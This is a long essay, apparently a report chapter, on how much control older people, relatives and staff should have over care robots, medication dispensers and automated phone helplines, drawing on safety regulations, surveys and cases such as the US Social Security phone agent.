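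The numbers here are invented, but the comparison explains why one default can't suit every action. It also has a limit, because someone who has not agreed to a robot undressing her has a right to be left alone, however small the calculated harm. A council might start from defaults like these:

| Action | If the user is silent | When to ask | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming an empty room | Go ahead at the agreed hours | Once, with an easy way to cancel | Mostly, by stopping it |
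| Moving her belongings | Leave them where they are | Each time, unless she has set a rule | Yes, if the robot records where they were |
| Changing the time of a reminder | Keep the old time | Each time | Yes, until the reminder is due |
| Lifting, washing or undressing | Do not start | Each time, and again before each new stage | Only in part |
| Calling for help after a fall | Call | In advance, when staff install the robot | Yes, during a short countdown |

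The robot also has to wait long enough for an answer. If a woman answers 95% of questions within 12 seconds and the robot asks her four questions a day, a 12-second limit will cut her off about once every five days. This hardly matters if the robot responds to her silence by leaving the carpet uncleaned, but it would be unacceptable if it started washing her.

The user could choose the waiting time, staff could choose it for her, or the robot could adjust it as it learns how quickly she responds. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of change customisation. It is intentional and easier to follow, but it takes effort and puts people with less time, confidence or technical knowledge at a disadvantage. Automatic adjustment avoids that effort but could go badly wrong. The robot might shorten its wait because the user never objects, when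 she actually can't hear the question. It would be safer to let the robot lengthen the wait by itself but allow only a person to shorten it.

### How much control do people want?

Older people differ in how much control they want over a robot. In Ajaykumar and Huang's interviews, a 74-year-old woman did not want a robot to decide when to clean, because she would have to run around picking things up first, but she would accept this if her grandchildren had tracked in a lot of dirt. Two men, aged 67 and 75, were open to a robot doing anything it was capable of. Yet the 75-year-old did not want it to feed his dog, because he and the dog talked to each other at mealtimes. Staff who set up a robot should ask about particular tasks, because a general question about control would have missed that exception.

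The review of socially assistive robots describes an experiment that compared two ways of operating an assistive robot, one more automated than the other. Older participants completed the tasks with both, but generally preferred the one that kept them actively involved. Participants in Antony and colleagues' study also insisted that the user must keep ultimate control, even if a therapist also instructs the robot. But one of them expected that people would never turn off a robot that served as a lifeline, as with another participant's emergency bracelet. For such a device, a way to silence a single false alarm would be more useful than an off switch.

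In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined what makes people feel in control of a robot. They asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university to imagine four versions of the same household robot: one the user steers, one the user teaches, one that acts on its manufacturer's programming, and one that a professional operates remotely. Participants rated their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, on a five-point scale.

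In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the ratings, a robot that the user steers scores 3.4 for sense of control. A robot that acts by itself after the user has taught it scores 0.9 less, or 2.5. A robot that somebody else operates remotely scores 2.0 less, or about 1.4, but 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. The manufacturer's robot both acts by itself and is programmed by somebody else, and it scores 1.5 rather than 0.5 because the two losses overlap. Involving another party thus reduced people's sense of control more than the robot's independence did.

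Participants wanted less control when little could go wrong. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, they most often preferred the robots that worked by themselves. For fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they strongly preferred to steer the robot and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Some gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer because they doubted they could control it well.

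None of these participants was old, and none used a robot, so a council can't learn from the results what its older users want. Doubts about steering may be more common among people with stiff hands or poor sight, which could make a robot that can be taught more attractive to them. Ajaykumar and Huang also think teaching a robot might help older people keep control, but it is unclear how many would want to.

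A powered wheelchair can share control with its user within a single task. On an ordinary model, the user steers with a joystick and the chair stops when she lets go. Designers can add sensors that halt the chair before a collision, correct its steering slightly, or drive it to the dining room. Each kind of help creates a different difficulty for someone with cognitive impairment. If the chair halts, she may not know why, so it should tell her what is in the way and which direction is clear. If it corrects her steering, she keeps moving but may feel that the joystick is broken. If it drives itself, she needs an obvious way to stop or redirect it when she changes her mind. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of feeding and navigation aids disliked full autonomy and wanted to take control at certain points.

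### What the safety rules require

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Products already on the market under the old rules by then may stay on sale. Under the new rules, most machines must have an emergency stop that is easy to identify, see and reach quickly, and that works in every operating mode. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which such a stop would not reduce the risk. Manufacturers must provide the stop as a backup to other safety measures, not as a substitute for them.

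These stop rules do not cover a machine's travelling function, meaning how it drives from place to place. A separate rule requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both. Enclosing a living room is impractical, so a home robot will have to rely on detection. The Regulation therefore depends more on the robot's sensors for safe driving than on a button the older person can reach. A council could still ask for such a button, since sensors can miss a thin walking stick or a foot under a blanket.

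A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may use the supervisory function only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must also be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly. These limits keep a stranger from steering the robot around an older person's bedroom, but they also mean that the supervisor can't finish a task that has gone wrong.

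The Regulation requires designers to adapt controls to the foreseeable characteristics of the operators. An older person who works the machine is an operator. If a carer works it, the older person may count only as someone exposed to its dangers, in which case the controls must suit the carer's eyesight and strength rather than the older person's. The rule that people in a lift should generally have their own control partly makes up for this.

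The main international standard for these robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. It covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist a person, or are ridden by people. ISO (2014) lists robot stopping under the requirements for safety-related control systems, which also set the safety performance those systems must achieve. A stop therefore has to be a dependable safety function, not just an ordinary software command. According to a catalogue summary, the standard also covers emergency stops, user interfaces, and limits on speed and force.

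In mid-2026, the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition was still current. The new edition also covers commercial service robots but excludes medical uses. This exclusion matters for older people because many hoists and powered wheelchairs are sold as medical devices, which have their own rules. ISO's 2024 draft has separate clauses on power failure, restarting and autonomous decisions. Its chapter on wearable robots covers loss of power near the start, which is sensible because these machines can be strapped to a person's legs.

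In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. This criticism needs some qualification, because the 2024 draft has a heading for verification under most hazards, and ISO (2020) had already published test methods for the first edition, with pass and fail criteria. However, the manufacturer chooses many of those tests based on its own risk assessment, so a robot could pass tests of braking and contact force without anyone finding out whether an 85-year-old can stop it. ISO's *Ageing societies — Guidance for enhancing safety and usability* (2026) covers smart-home products for older people, but only as guidance.

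### How many people have to test a stop?

Suppose a manufacturer asks 30 older people to stop a robot during a lift, and all of them succeed. The true failure rate could still be about 10%. If one user in ten were unable to stop the robot, all 30 people would still succeed in about 4% of such tests (0.9³⁰).

Statisticians express this as an upper 95% limit, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result. If no tester fails, the limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of testers. For 30 testers, the exact limit is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a good approximation, in this case 10%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of users would fail, the manufacturer needs about 300 testers and no failures. If one tester fails, the manufacturer needs about 475 testers in total.

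Asking 30 people to stop the robot ten times each would not be enough. Someone who can't reach the button will probably fail all ten times, so the 300 attempts still provide information about only 30 people. Repeated attempts are useful for measuring how often the same person fails when tired or startled.

The calculation also assumes that the testers resemble the eventual users. Testing 300 healthy 68-year-olds would show very little about frail 88-year-olds. If everyone waits with a finger over the button, the test also skips the steps of noticing and deciding. A better test would give people something else to do, have the robot make a harmless mistake without warning, and record which steps each person completes.

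Few councils can recruit 300 frail testers, and frail people should not have to take risks for a product trial. A small test is still worth doing because it can find common problems. If 10% of users can't stop the robot, a group of 30 testers has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The manufacturer can then fix the problem, but it should not advertise the stop as 99% reliable. For rarer failures, the council has to rely on slow movement, safe defaults and records of every attempt to stop the robot in ordinary use.

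### Stopping the medication dispenser

The same six steps apply when a dispenser gives the 82-year-old woman a sachet containing the blood-pressure tablet that her doctor has stopped.

| Step | What gets in her way | What the dispenser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The sachet comes out as smoothly as a correct one | Announce the number of tablets and any change since yesterday |
| Understand | The print is small and the drug has an unfamiliar name | Show in large letters what each tablet is for |
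| Decide | She fears missing a dose or causing trouble | Tell her how long she can safely wait |
| Reach the control | Her fingers are stiff and the box is on a high shelf | Provide one large button, with a spoken alternative |
| Act in time | The dispenser locks the dose away, or she has already swallowed it | Give her longer to decide, within limits set by the nurse |
| See that it worked | A silent box could be waiting, jammed or switched off | Confirm that it is holding this dose and when the next one is due |

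If no one has entered the change, the dispenser can't announce it, and the woman may be the only one who knows that the doctor stopped the tablet.

She can already refuse a dose without pressing anything, because the dispenser locks away an untaken dose and alerts staff. But the alert doesn't show whether she has refused the dose, is asleep, is out or is lying on the floor. With a button marked "Something is wrong", she could let the nurse know that she is awake and has a reason for not taking it. The button should hold back only the current sachet and leave the later doses on schedule, unlike Council B's red button, which stopped them all.

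The older person should be able to cancel a hold on a dose for as long as the nurse considers the dose safe to take late. She can't undo a tablet she has swallowed, so the best time for the dispenser to check with her is just before she opens the sachet. Asking at every dose would soon annoy her, and she would probably learn to agree without listening. It would be better to ask only when the contents have changed or after a long gap.

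The button would also create work. A council with 300 dispensers, each releasing two doses a day, would get six messages a day if people held back 1% of doses, and 30 if they held back 5%. Some people would hold back a correct dose by mistake, for example because the tablet was a new colour. The council should estimate the number of messages before it installs the buttons, since holding back a dose is only safe if a nurse checks it before the medicine is overdue.

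## Who should hold the override when the user has dementia or others disagree?

No single person should hold the override for everything a robot does. Who holds it should depend on the decision, how clearly the older user is thinking at the time, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. For example, giving an older woman a button that stops a robot from giving her a pill makes sense if she can explain why she pressed it, or if a nurse can find out why in time. Dementia can make both harder. Relatives and staff may then want the power to overrule her, and they don't always agree.

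### Capacity belongs to one decision at one time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis of dementia alone does not determine whether someone has this capacity. Elsa, an invented care home resident with moderate dementia, knows whether she wants a bath and which carer she likes, but she can't compare two operations. She can follow an explanation after breakfast that she couldn't follow in the evening, and an infection may leave her confused for a week. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks capacity either, since people without dementia also make unwise choices.

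A robot with one switch between "user" and "carer" doesn't suit someone whose capacity varies with the decision and the time of day. Suppose Elsa's robot deals with five kinds of decision, each of which can come up in the morning or the evening. She can always make two of them, can make another two only in the morning, and can never make the fifth, so she has capacity in six of the ten combinations of decision and time. Setting the switch to "user" leaves her alone with the four decisions she can't make, while setting it to "carer" gives somebody else the six she can. A separate setting for each kind of decision would cut the mistakes to two, and staff could avoid those by asking her in the morning.

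The robot should not assess her capacity itself. An assessor has to explain the choice in several ways, listen to her reasons and notice whether she has misheard. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, point out that an older person's abilities may not stay the same. They suggest that something like a driving test might suit people who use machines to become more mobile. That seems reasonable for a powered suit, but one test result would apply for months, even if the person's abilities varied from day to day.

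### Refusal, safety and the dignity of risk

The simplest rule is that a robot always obeys the user's refusal. It is her body, and she has to live with the result. If the robot sometimes ignores "let go", she can never be sure that it will obey her, even on the many occasions when nobody would object to her refusal.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe a framework by the ethicists Sorell and Draper that comes close to this rule. It lists six values for companion robots (autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness) and ranks autonomy highest. Sorell and Draper reason that a 45-year-old may risk a bruise without asking anyone, and that people should keep this freedom as they grow old. Safety should take priority only when the likely harm is serious. But the framework is for older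 people who live independently, so it does not settle what a robot should do for someone who may not understand the choice.

Dignity of risk extends the argument to people who need care. Robert Perske, who wrote about people with learning disabilities, argued in 1972 that protecting someone from every risk also takes away part of an ordinary life. If a robot stops Elsa from walking to the garden, the home should count the lost walk as a harm, just as it would a bruise. Sitting still would also weaken her and make her next walk more dangerous. However, a home can use dignity of risk as an excuse. If it lets Elsa walk alone because it is short of staff, it is neglecting her, unless she wants to walk.

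The argument for overriding a refusal on safety grounds is strongest when the person doesn't know about the danger. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, the choice is generally his, though Mill made an exception for someone who is delirious. A serious fall would also prevent Elsa from making many later choices, so even someone who cares mainly about autonomy has a reason to prevent it.

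Sharkey and Sharkey accept that it seems advisable for a robot to stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, but they doubt that anyone can trust its sensors and software to decide what counts as dangerous. A robot that turns off a forgotten cooker could also gently restrain someone from climbing on a chair. They warn that this could be a slippery slope to "authoritarian robotics", in which a robot might take fattening food away from its user. They compare using such technology to keep a person indoors with imprisonment without trial.

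This kind of slide isn't inevitable, but every step of it can be taken with the same hardware. A robot strong enough to hold Elsa back from the stairs can also hold her in a chair when the night shift is short-staffed, so it matters a great deal who may add to the list of dangers.

A hypothetical example illustrates their doubt about the software. Suppose people ask robots to let go 1,000 times near some hazard, and would fall on 20 of those occasions if released. A detector that recognises 90% of the dangerous moments, and wrongly reports danger in 10% of the harmless ones, would make the robots hold on 116 times. Of those holds, 98 (84%) would be unnecessary. Each unnecessary hold would restrain someone against her will, which is more serious than the nuisance of a false alarm that only prompts a question.

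Sharkey and Sharkey prefer the example of a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed for one man with dementia, after recording his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker or taps if he left them on, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. It never locked the door, but if he left, it alerted staff in the building. His continence and sleep improved. Results from a system built around one man can't show how well it would work for others, but it was sensible to have the system act on objects and prompt him before it involved anyone else.

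### Supported decisions and advance instructions

In substitute decision-making, another person decides on someone's behalf. Supported decision-making, the approach associated with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, gives people whatever help they need to decide for themselves, such as plain words, pictures, more time or a friend they trust. *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) applies this approach to care technology, arguing that people judged to lack legal capacity must have support to make their own decisions about technology rather than have someone else decide for them. Older people should also have an alternative without the technology, and be able to change their minds without losing care.

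On this view, a robot can become a substitute decision-maker. If relatives and managers write the rules by which it locks a door or refuses a request, they have decided for the user in advance. But some people can't express a clear wish however much support they get. Others then have to interpret what they would want, and can easily do so in whatever way suits the staff rota. Support also takes minutes, which is too slow to prevent a fall that happens in a second or two.

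It can also be hard to tell whether a person who goes along with things consents to them. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court rejected its own 2014 test for deprivation of liberty, which had focused on continuous supervision and lack of freedom to leave, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) explains. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes the court's new reasoning that a person without legal capacity may still have a basic understanding of her situation and show that she accepts it, and that an assessment should then respect her opinion. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

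The ruling takes the views of people with dementia seriously, but critics fear that it will make confinement easier. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) says it arguably permits a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against unlawful detention. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Robots give some grounds for this fear. If a walking aid never lets go when Elsa asks, she may stop asking, and a visitor would think she was happy to be out for a walk. The court itself warned that services could misuse physical restraint devices and electronic monitoring. Its ruling also concerns the whole care arrangement, so Elsa's acceptance of life in the home does not mean that she agrees each time a machine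 grips her.

Elsa could have given instructions while she still had capacity. She might have said in advance that a walking aid should hold her near stairs even if she objects, or that her son may never watch her by camera. Following these instructions respects a decision she was able to weigh, and it can settle a quarrel between relatives. But she may feel differently now. She may have feared a broken hip above all when she was 78, but be terrified at 84 of a machine she doesn't recognise.

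People also find it hard to predict how they will feel about a robot they have never used. In *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) brought a robot into residents' rooms at an American senior living facility. One resident had been curious about the idea and smiled when the robot came in, but soon became too distressed to continue. Another was sure it should deliver the post in silence, then asked for spoken updates after trying it. If a few minutes can change people's minds this much, an instruction written years earlier about an unknown machine deserves little weight. Crowther and McGregor think much more work is needed on how specific such instructions must be, because the technology keeps changing. An instruction would be more convincing if the person had practised with the actual device and renewed her decision every few months for as long as she could.

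### What residents, relatives and staff want

Zhong and Schmiedel asked 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would escort residents to therapy. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Because a robot can repeat a request indefinitely, it needs a firm limit on how many times it asks, or it will wear the resident down.

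The groups disagreed about whether residents should return to their rooms alone. Some residents wanted to, one of them so as not to burden the robot. Caregivers worried about residents who can't judge the danger, and one said that "in this case, safety comes first". Staff would also have to leave other residents to search for anyone who got lost. It makes sense to treat this differently from refusing therapy, because a resident who refuses stays where she is and can go another day, but one who falls in a corridor can't undo the fall.

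Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff. This would work in a corridor where a carer can catch up within a minute, but not at the top of a staircase. Residents should also know that the robot notifies staff, or they will feel that it is informing on them.

Participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups of older people, relatives and paid carers also put autonomy first, except when safety was at risk. Most disputes between residents and staff are about safety, so this is a large exception.

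Staff raised the same conflict in the American facility, where Stegner and colleagues worked with nine residents aged 77 to 94 and then interviewed three caregivers. All three caregivers wanted some supervision of the robot but thought residents should be able to make requests. They worried, for example, that a resident might ask it for food that interacts badly with her medication. One described preserving people's dignity and choices while doing what is safest as an "ethical question." Residents and caregivers were interviewed separately, so the study does not show how the two groups would settle a real dispute. Every resident could give informed consent, so the study also leaves out the hardest cases, those of people who cannot.

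The best quantitative source is *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2020 survey of 825 American adults. Of these, 496 were over 64, and 201 reported memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory. Respondents rated five ways of controlling technology that others might use in their care.

| Form of control | Rated very or extremely important |
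|---|---|
| Pausing a device at home for privacy | 94% |
| Controlling when a video robot is on | 88% |
| Trying a device before deciding to keep it | 84% |
| Occasional reminders of what it records | 76% |
| Being asked whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

Berridge and colleagues found no statistically significant link between memory problems and the importance people gave to control, so nobody should assume that a worried or forgetful person cares less about a pause button. But the respondents filled in an online form, about three-quarters had a degree, and 96% were white. Probably few of them had moderate dementia, and people who do could have different views.

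### Who may change the settings, see the data or watch?

A relative who helps with a robot often needs only one kind of access. An app that gives every family member full control lets them interfere as easily as help. The older user may also be unable to tell who changed a setting. In the video by Wang and colleagues, for example, somebody may have altered the dose time.

| Permission | A good use | How it can go wrong | A possible limit |
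|---|---|---|---|
| Change settings | A daughter makes the voice louder | A son turns off the call for help | A second person outside the family sees every change |
| See data | Relatives learn that she hasn't got up | They question her about every trip to the toilet | Share unusual events, not a full diary |
| Watch by camera | The family joins her for a birthday | Somebody looks in while she undresses | The robot asks first, and silence means no |
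| Give others access | A neighbour helps for a fortnight | One relative shuts out the rest | Access expires, and nobody in the family can remove her advocate |

In the survey, 62% of respondents were comfortable in normal times with a video robot that their main supporter could drive around their home. Since 88% also wanted control over when it was on, many evidently accepted the robot on that condition. People who lived alone were less comfortable having their location or speech recorded. Respondents whose parents had a history of dementia were more comfortable with the video robot. Perhaps they remembered worrying about a parent, but the survey can't confirm this.

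Relatives may also misjudge what the older person can manage. Berridge and colleagues describe a study of Meals on Wheels recipients and their adult children. The children liked remote monitoring more than their parents did, and most underestimated how well their parents understood the devices. In an observational study of people with dementia and their carers, sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict movement, take away privileges and visit less. Carers can do this without meaning harm. For example, someone who gets an alert each time her mother stands up may well start telling her to sit down.

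Professionals disagree about cameras too. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that films the bathroom to detect falls. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted it to stop immediately, but caregivers thought they needed the pictures to do their job. In response, Kim and colleagues designed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints and doesn't store the camera images. This removes part of the conflict but doesn't settle who was right, and a person who doesn't want a camera in her bathroom may still object.

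Dementia makes a camera more intrusive because a person may forget that it is there. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a robot should do the equivalent of knocking, and ask whether children should be allowed to sign away a parent's privacy. A visible light and a spoken reminder would help, but neither amounts to consent. A pause button helps only if pausing is private. If a woman's son gets a message every time she pauses the camera, and calls to ask what she is hiding, she will soon stop using the button. The fall alarm should keep working during a pause so that she doesn't have to give up safety for privacy.

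Family control can become abuse when one relative controls the robot, phone and money of a woman with dementia. That relative could use the robot to listen to her visitors, give her orders or check whether she has complained. Others may blame her complaints on her dementia. A council should therefore give her a way to contact someone outside the family without relatives being able to see or block it, and a member of staff should sometimes speak to her alone. When relatives merely disagree, for example about a camera in the bedroom, the less intrusive setting should apply until someone with proper authority decides, so that the choice isn't left to whoever knows the password.

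### "Let go" at the top of the stairs

Elsa is walking along an upstairs corridor with a motorised walking aid that has a padded support around her waist. Two metres from the stairs, she says, "Let go of me." The nearest carer is 90 seconds away. The aid has a map of the building and can measure how much of her weight it carries, but it can't detect why she spoke. The support may be pinching her, or she may need the toilet. She may believe that she is at home and that her husband is waiting downstairs.

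| Position | What the aid does | What its designers must build | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her refusal is final | Stops, and releases her as soon as she has her balance | A release that can't drop her, and speech recognition that catches a quiet or muddled refusal | She may not know the stairs are there |
| Safety may override it | Keeps hold and calls staff | A danger detector with known error rates, a time limit and a record of every hold | She may struggle, and many holds may be unnecessary |
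| She decides with support | Stops, keeps her steady, mentions the stairs and asks what she wants | Short phrases she understands, a familiar voice and a quick link to someone she trusts | She may fall before she has decided |
| Her earlier instruction applies | Holds or releases her, as she agreed before | A dated record based on practice with this aid, and a way to withdraw it | She may no longer want what she wanted then |

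People on all sides agree that the aid should not keep walking or let her drop. It should stop at once and support her weight without pulling her anywhere. It should then say, "There are stairs in front of you. Would you like to sit down?" and call the carer. If she answers that she knows about the stairs and wants to hold the rail, the aid should take her to the rail and release her there. The case for overriding her depended on her not understanding the danger, and her answer shows that she does.

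If Elsa only repeats "let go", or talks about her husband, the aid should hold her until the carer arrives. An earlier signed instruction from her would strengthen the case for holding her, but if she is frightened now, the carer should still release her as soon as it is safe. The hold can cause a fall if she fights it, so it must be gentle and short. Two minutes would be a reasonable limit. A home that can't promise that somebody will always come within that time should not send her past the stairs with the aid.

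Planning a route that keeps away from the stairs would be better still. Everywhere else, the aid should release Elsa when she says "let go", as soon as she has her balance. If she says it 40 times a month and only two of those times are near the stairs, the aid should release her the other 38 times. Staff should ask her about the remaining two the next morning, when she is more likely to be able to explain.

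## Can an older person reach a human when the machine fails?

Elsa's carer can get to her in 90 seconds because they are in the same building. An older person at home may have to phone for help, and another machine may answer first. The human fallback is the person who takes over when a machine fails or when the user asks for someone. To reach them, the user has to ask in a way the system recognises. Somebody then has to answer, see what has gone wrong and have the power to put it right. Public bodies mostly publish how quickly somebody answers, which is little guide to whether the other steps work.

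### Getting past the phone agent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and other benefits to about 75 million people, put an AI phone agent on its national helpline in April 2025. A synthetic voice asks "How can I help you today?" and tries to answer, and callers who want a member of staff can say "agent", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, the American membership organisation for older people. The system draws on prepared answers to 74 common questions, according to an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

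A caller who knows the right word to say can reach a person. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes how John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments. The phone agent kept giving stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the system seemed to malfunction. The agency's former chief information officer told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a tool under the previous administration but had wanted to clean up the policy information behind it first.

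DREDF's *Barriers to Disability Benefits* (2026), a report from an American disability rights group, draws on interviews with 52 lawyers and benefits specialists between July and September 2025. Several had struggled to reach staff in the first weeks, then worked out which words to say and how often to repeat them. They ring the agency all the time, but a pensioner who rings once every two years has to work this out again each time.

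AARP made about 25 test calls, which it admits were not a scientific sample. When asked how to estimate a benefit, the automated phone agent recommended the website. When asked again, it repeated that advice and added that callers who couldn't apply online should say "agent". A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the tool had improved dramatically since its launch, but that it still cut some clients off because it treated their question as answered.

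A better system could treat "person", "help", a pressed zero, a long silence or two failed answers as a request for staff, so that callers would not need to know a particular word. This would send more calls to staff, but perhaps not many more. In the year to September 2025, automation handled 35 million calls to the helpline and staff handled 33 million. If one in twenty automated calls went to staff instead, they would have about 5% more calls.

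The agency can't easily tell how many callers need to reach a person. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their problem was solved at the first contact, but the agency offers the survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. It counts a call handled by automation as a caller served. The audit found that between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task. Some had probably dialled by mistake or changed their minds, and others must have given up.

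### What the waiting times leave out

The case for automation rests on call volume. The helpline served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. Someone who only wants a replacement Medicare card can order one at midnight without queueing, which leaves staff free for harder questions. The Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that service had improved.

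The main published figure, the "average speed of answer", is easy to misread. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call back. A caller who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

| Month | Published average | Average for callers who stayed on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
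| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

All three measures improved over the year. The published wait averaged 15 minutes for the whole year, but callbacks were counted as zero minutes. Of the 33.1 million people who reached an employee, 9.3 million held and 23.8 million got a callback. Those who held must therefore have waited about 53 minutes on average (15 × 33.1 / 9.3). Callbacks took 108.6 minutes on average, so the average wait for both groups combined was about an hour and a half.

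Waiting for a callback is less tiring than holding, and several of DREDF's interviewees welcomed the option. It works less well for an older person who is slow to reach the phone or doesn't hear it, because the system tries three times and then records the call as abandoned. If staff haven't returned a call by the end of the day, the agency cancels it rather than carrying it over to the next morning.

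The figures for 2026 are much better. Social Security Administration (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July, and *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the year to September, with automation handling 40% of calls. The share of calls that end without any service is a fairer measure. The Social Security Administration's operations table shows 48.3 million calls to the helpline between October 2025 and April 2026, of which staff served 22.9 million and automation 13.2 million. That leaves about a quarter unserved, compared with just over half in the same months two years earlier. Critics of the phone agent should acknowledge this large improvement, but 12 million calls in seven months still ended without service.

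More people answering phones also helped. In July 2025, when the phone agent had already been in place for three months, the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the helpline, and the published average fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

### Reaching someone who can't help

When the agency moved its field offices, the local branches that handle individual cases, onto the new phone system, it began sending calls from busy offices to quieter ones. Staff there often couldn't see the whole file or act on it. One benefits specialist told DREDF's researchers that it had become easy to get a human on the line, but "They just can't help you." Employees on the national helpline told callers to ring their local office, and those calls might be rerouted again. The agency told the auditors that helpline staff did not transfer callers to other employees, so each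 referral meant a new call.

The agency later changed its software so that every field office could open and amend every claim. DREDF heard informally that problems persisted, and a survey taken after the change supports this. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, surveyed 187 people who represent claimants in May 2026. Nearly half rarely or never solved a client's problem with a single contact, and more than 70% needed an average of three or more contacts. Several described reaching staff in other offices who could not or would not act on the case.

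These respondents deal mainly with difficult disability claims, so their experience overstates the trouble a typical pensioner would have. The agency called the DREDF report "biased" in its reply to Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026), and pointed to its smaller backlog of claims. Both accounts can be true, because a service can become faster for people with simple requests while those with complicated ones try repeatedly without success. A single average will mostly reflect the simple requests.

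The agency's operations table shows a similar shift among callers who reached staff. Between the same two seven-month periods, the number served by helpline staff rose by 40%, while the number served by field office staff fell by 20%. The total rose by about 12%, which is impressive for an agency that had lost 15% of its permanent staff, but fewer callers spoke to the local employees who handle their cases.

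Dolores Taylor, aged 84, lives in a remote Alaskan town and needed to give the agency her new bank details after her old account closed. According to AARP, she couldn't reach anyone at the local office or on the helpline, and a callback she requested never came. The website locked her out because it didn't recognise her middle initial. By then her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem after the agency's own channels had failed.

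### Kiosks with a queue behind them

Someone using a kiosk often has no way to ask it for a human. *Bridging accessibility gaps in self-service environments with mobile conversational AI* (Hong, Kim and colleagues) reports that the number of self-service kiosks in South Korea tripled within two years, and describes older adults abandoning tasks on them. Government offices, hospitals, universities and other public bodies had about 180,000 kiosks in 2021. The Korea Times (2026) cites a government survey in which more than 60% of people aged 60 or over lacked the basic digital skills needed for public or commercial services.

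Older people using kiosks can struggle with social pressure as well as with the screen. The Asia Business Daily's *KT, Free Distribution of Kiosk Training App for Seniors* reports a 2020 survey by the Korea Consumer Agency that included 245 kiosk users aged 65 and over. About half (51.5%) named complicated steps as a difficulty, and 49% felt pressure from the people waiting behind them.

A button that calls staff doesn't remove the pressure from people waiting behind. In 2021 a reporter for The Asia Business Daily watched an older customer at a hamburger restaurant tap the screen several times and then press the staff button. An employee came and completed the order, but the people behind gave disapproving looks. The fallback had worked by the usual measures, yet the customer may hesitate to press the button again. A benefits office that counts button presses would take that reluctance as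 a sign that its kiosk had become easier to use. A counter with its own queue, or a bell that brings someone to a seat, would let people ask for help without holding anyone up.

South Korean public institutions have had to install accessible kiosks since January 2024. The Asia Business Daily reported soon afterwards that only about 40 products met all of the roughly 50 conditions. Accessible hardware helps people read the screen and reach the buttons, but many users also want help from a person. In a survey of disabled people reported by the same newspaper, 78.7% of those with impaired vision and 64.6% of wheelchair users named staff or call bells as the most necessary improvement. These figures are not specific to older people, though many older people have similar impairments.

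Training is the other common remedy. Digital Journal's *South Korea aims to save seniors lost in digital age* (2026) describes a class in which a 79-year-old woman managed to place an online order. Such practice may well build confidence, but it won't help her when the machine rejects her card for no visible reason.

### Australia's single front door

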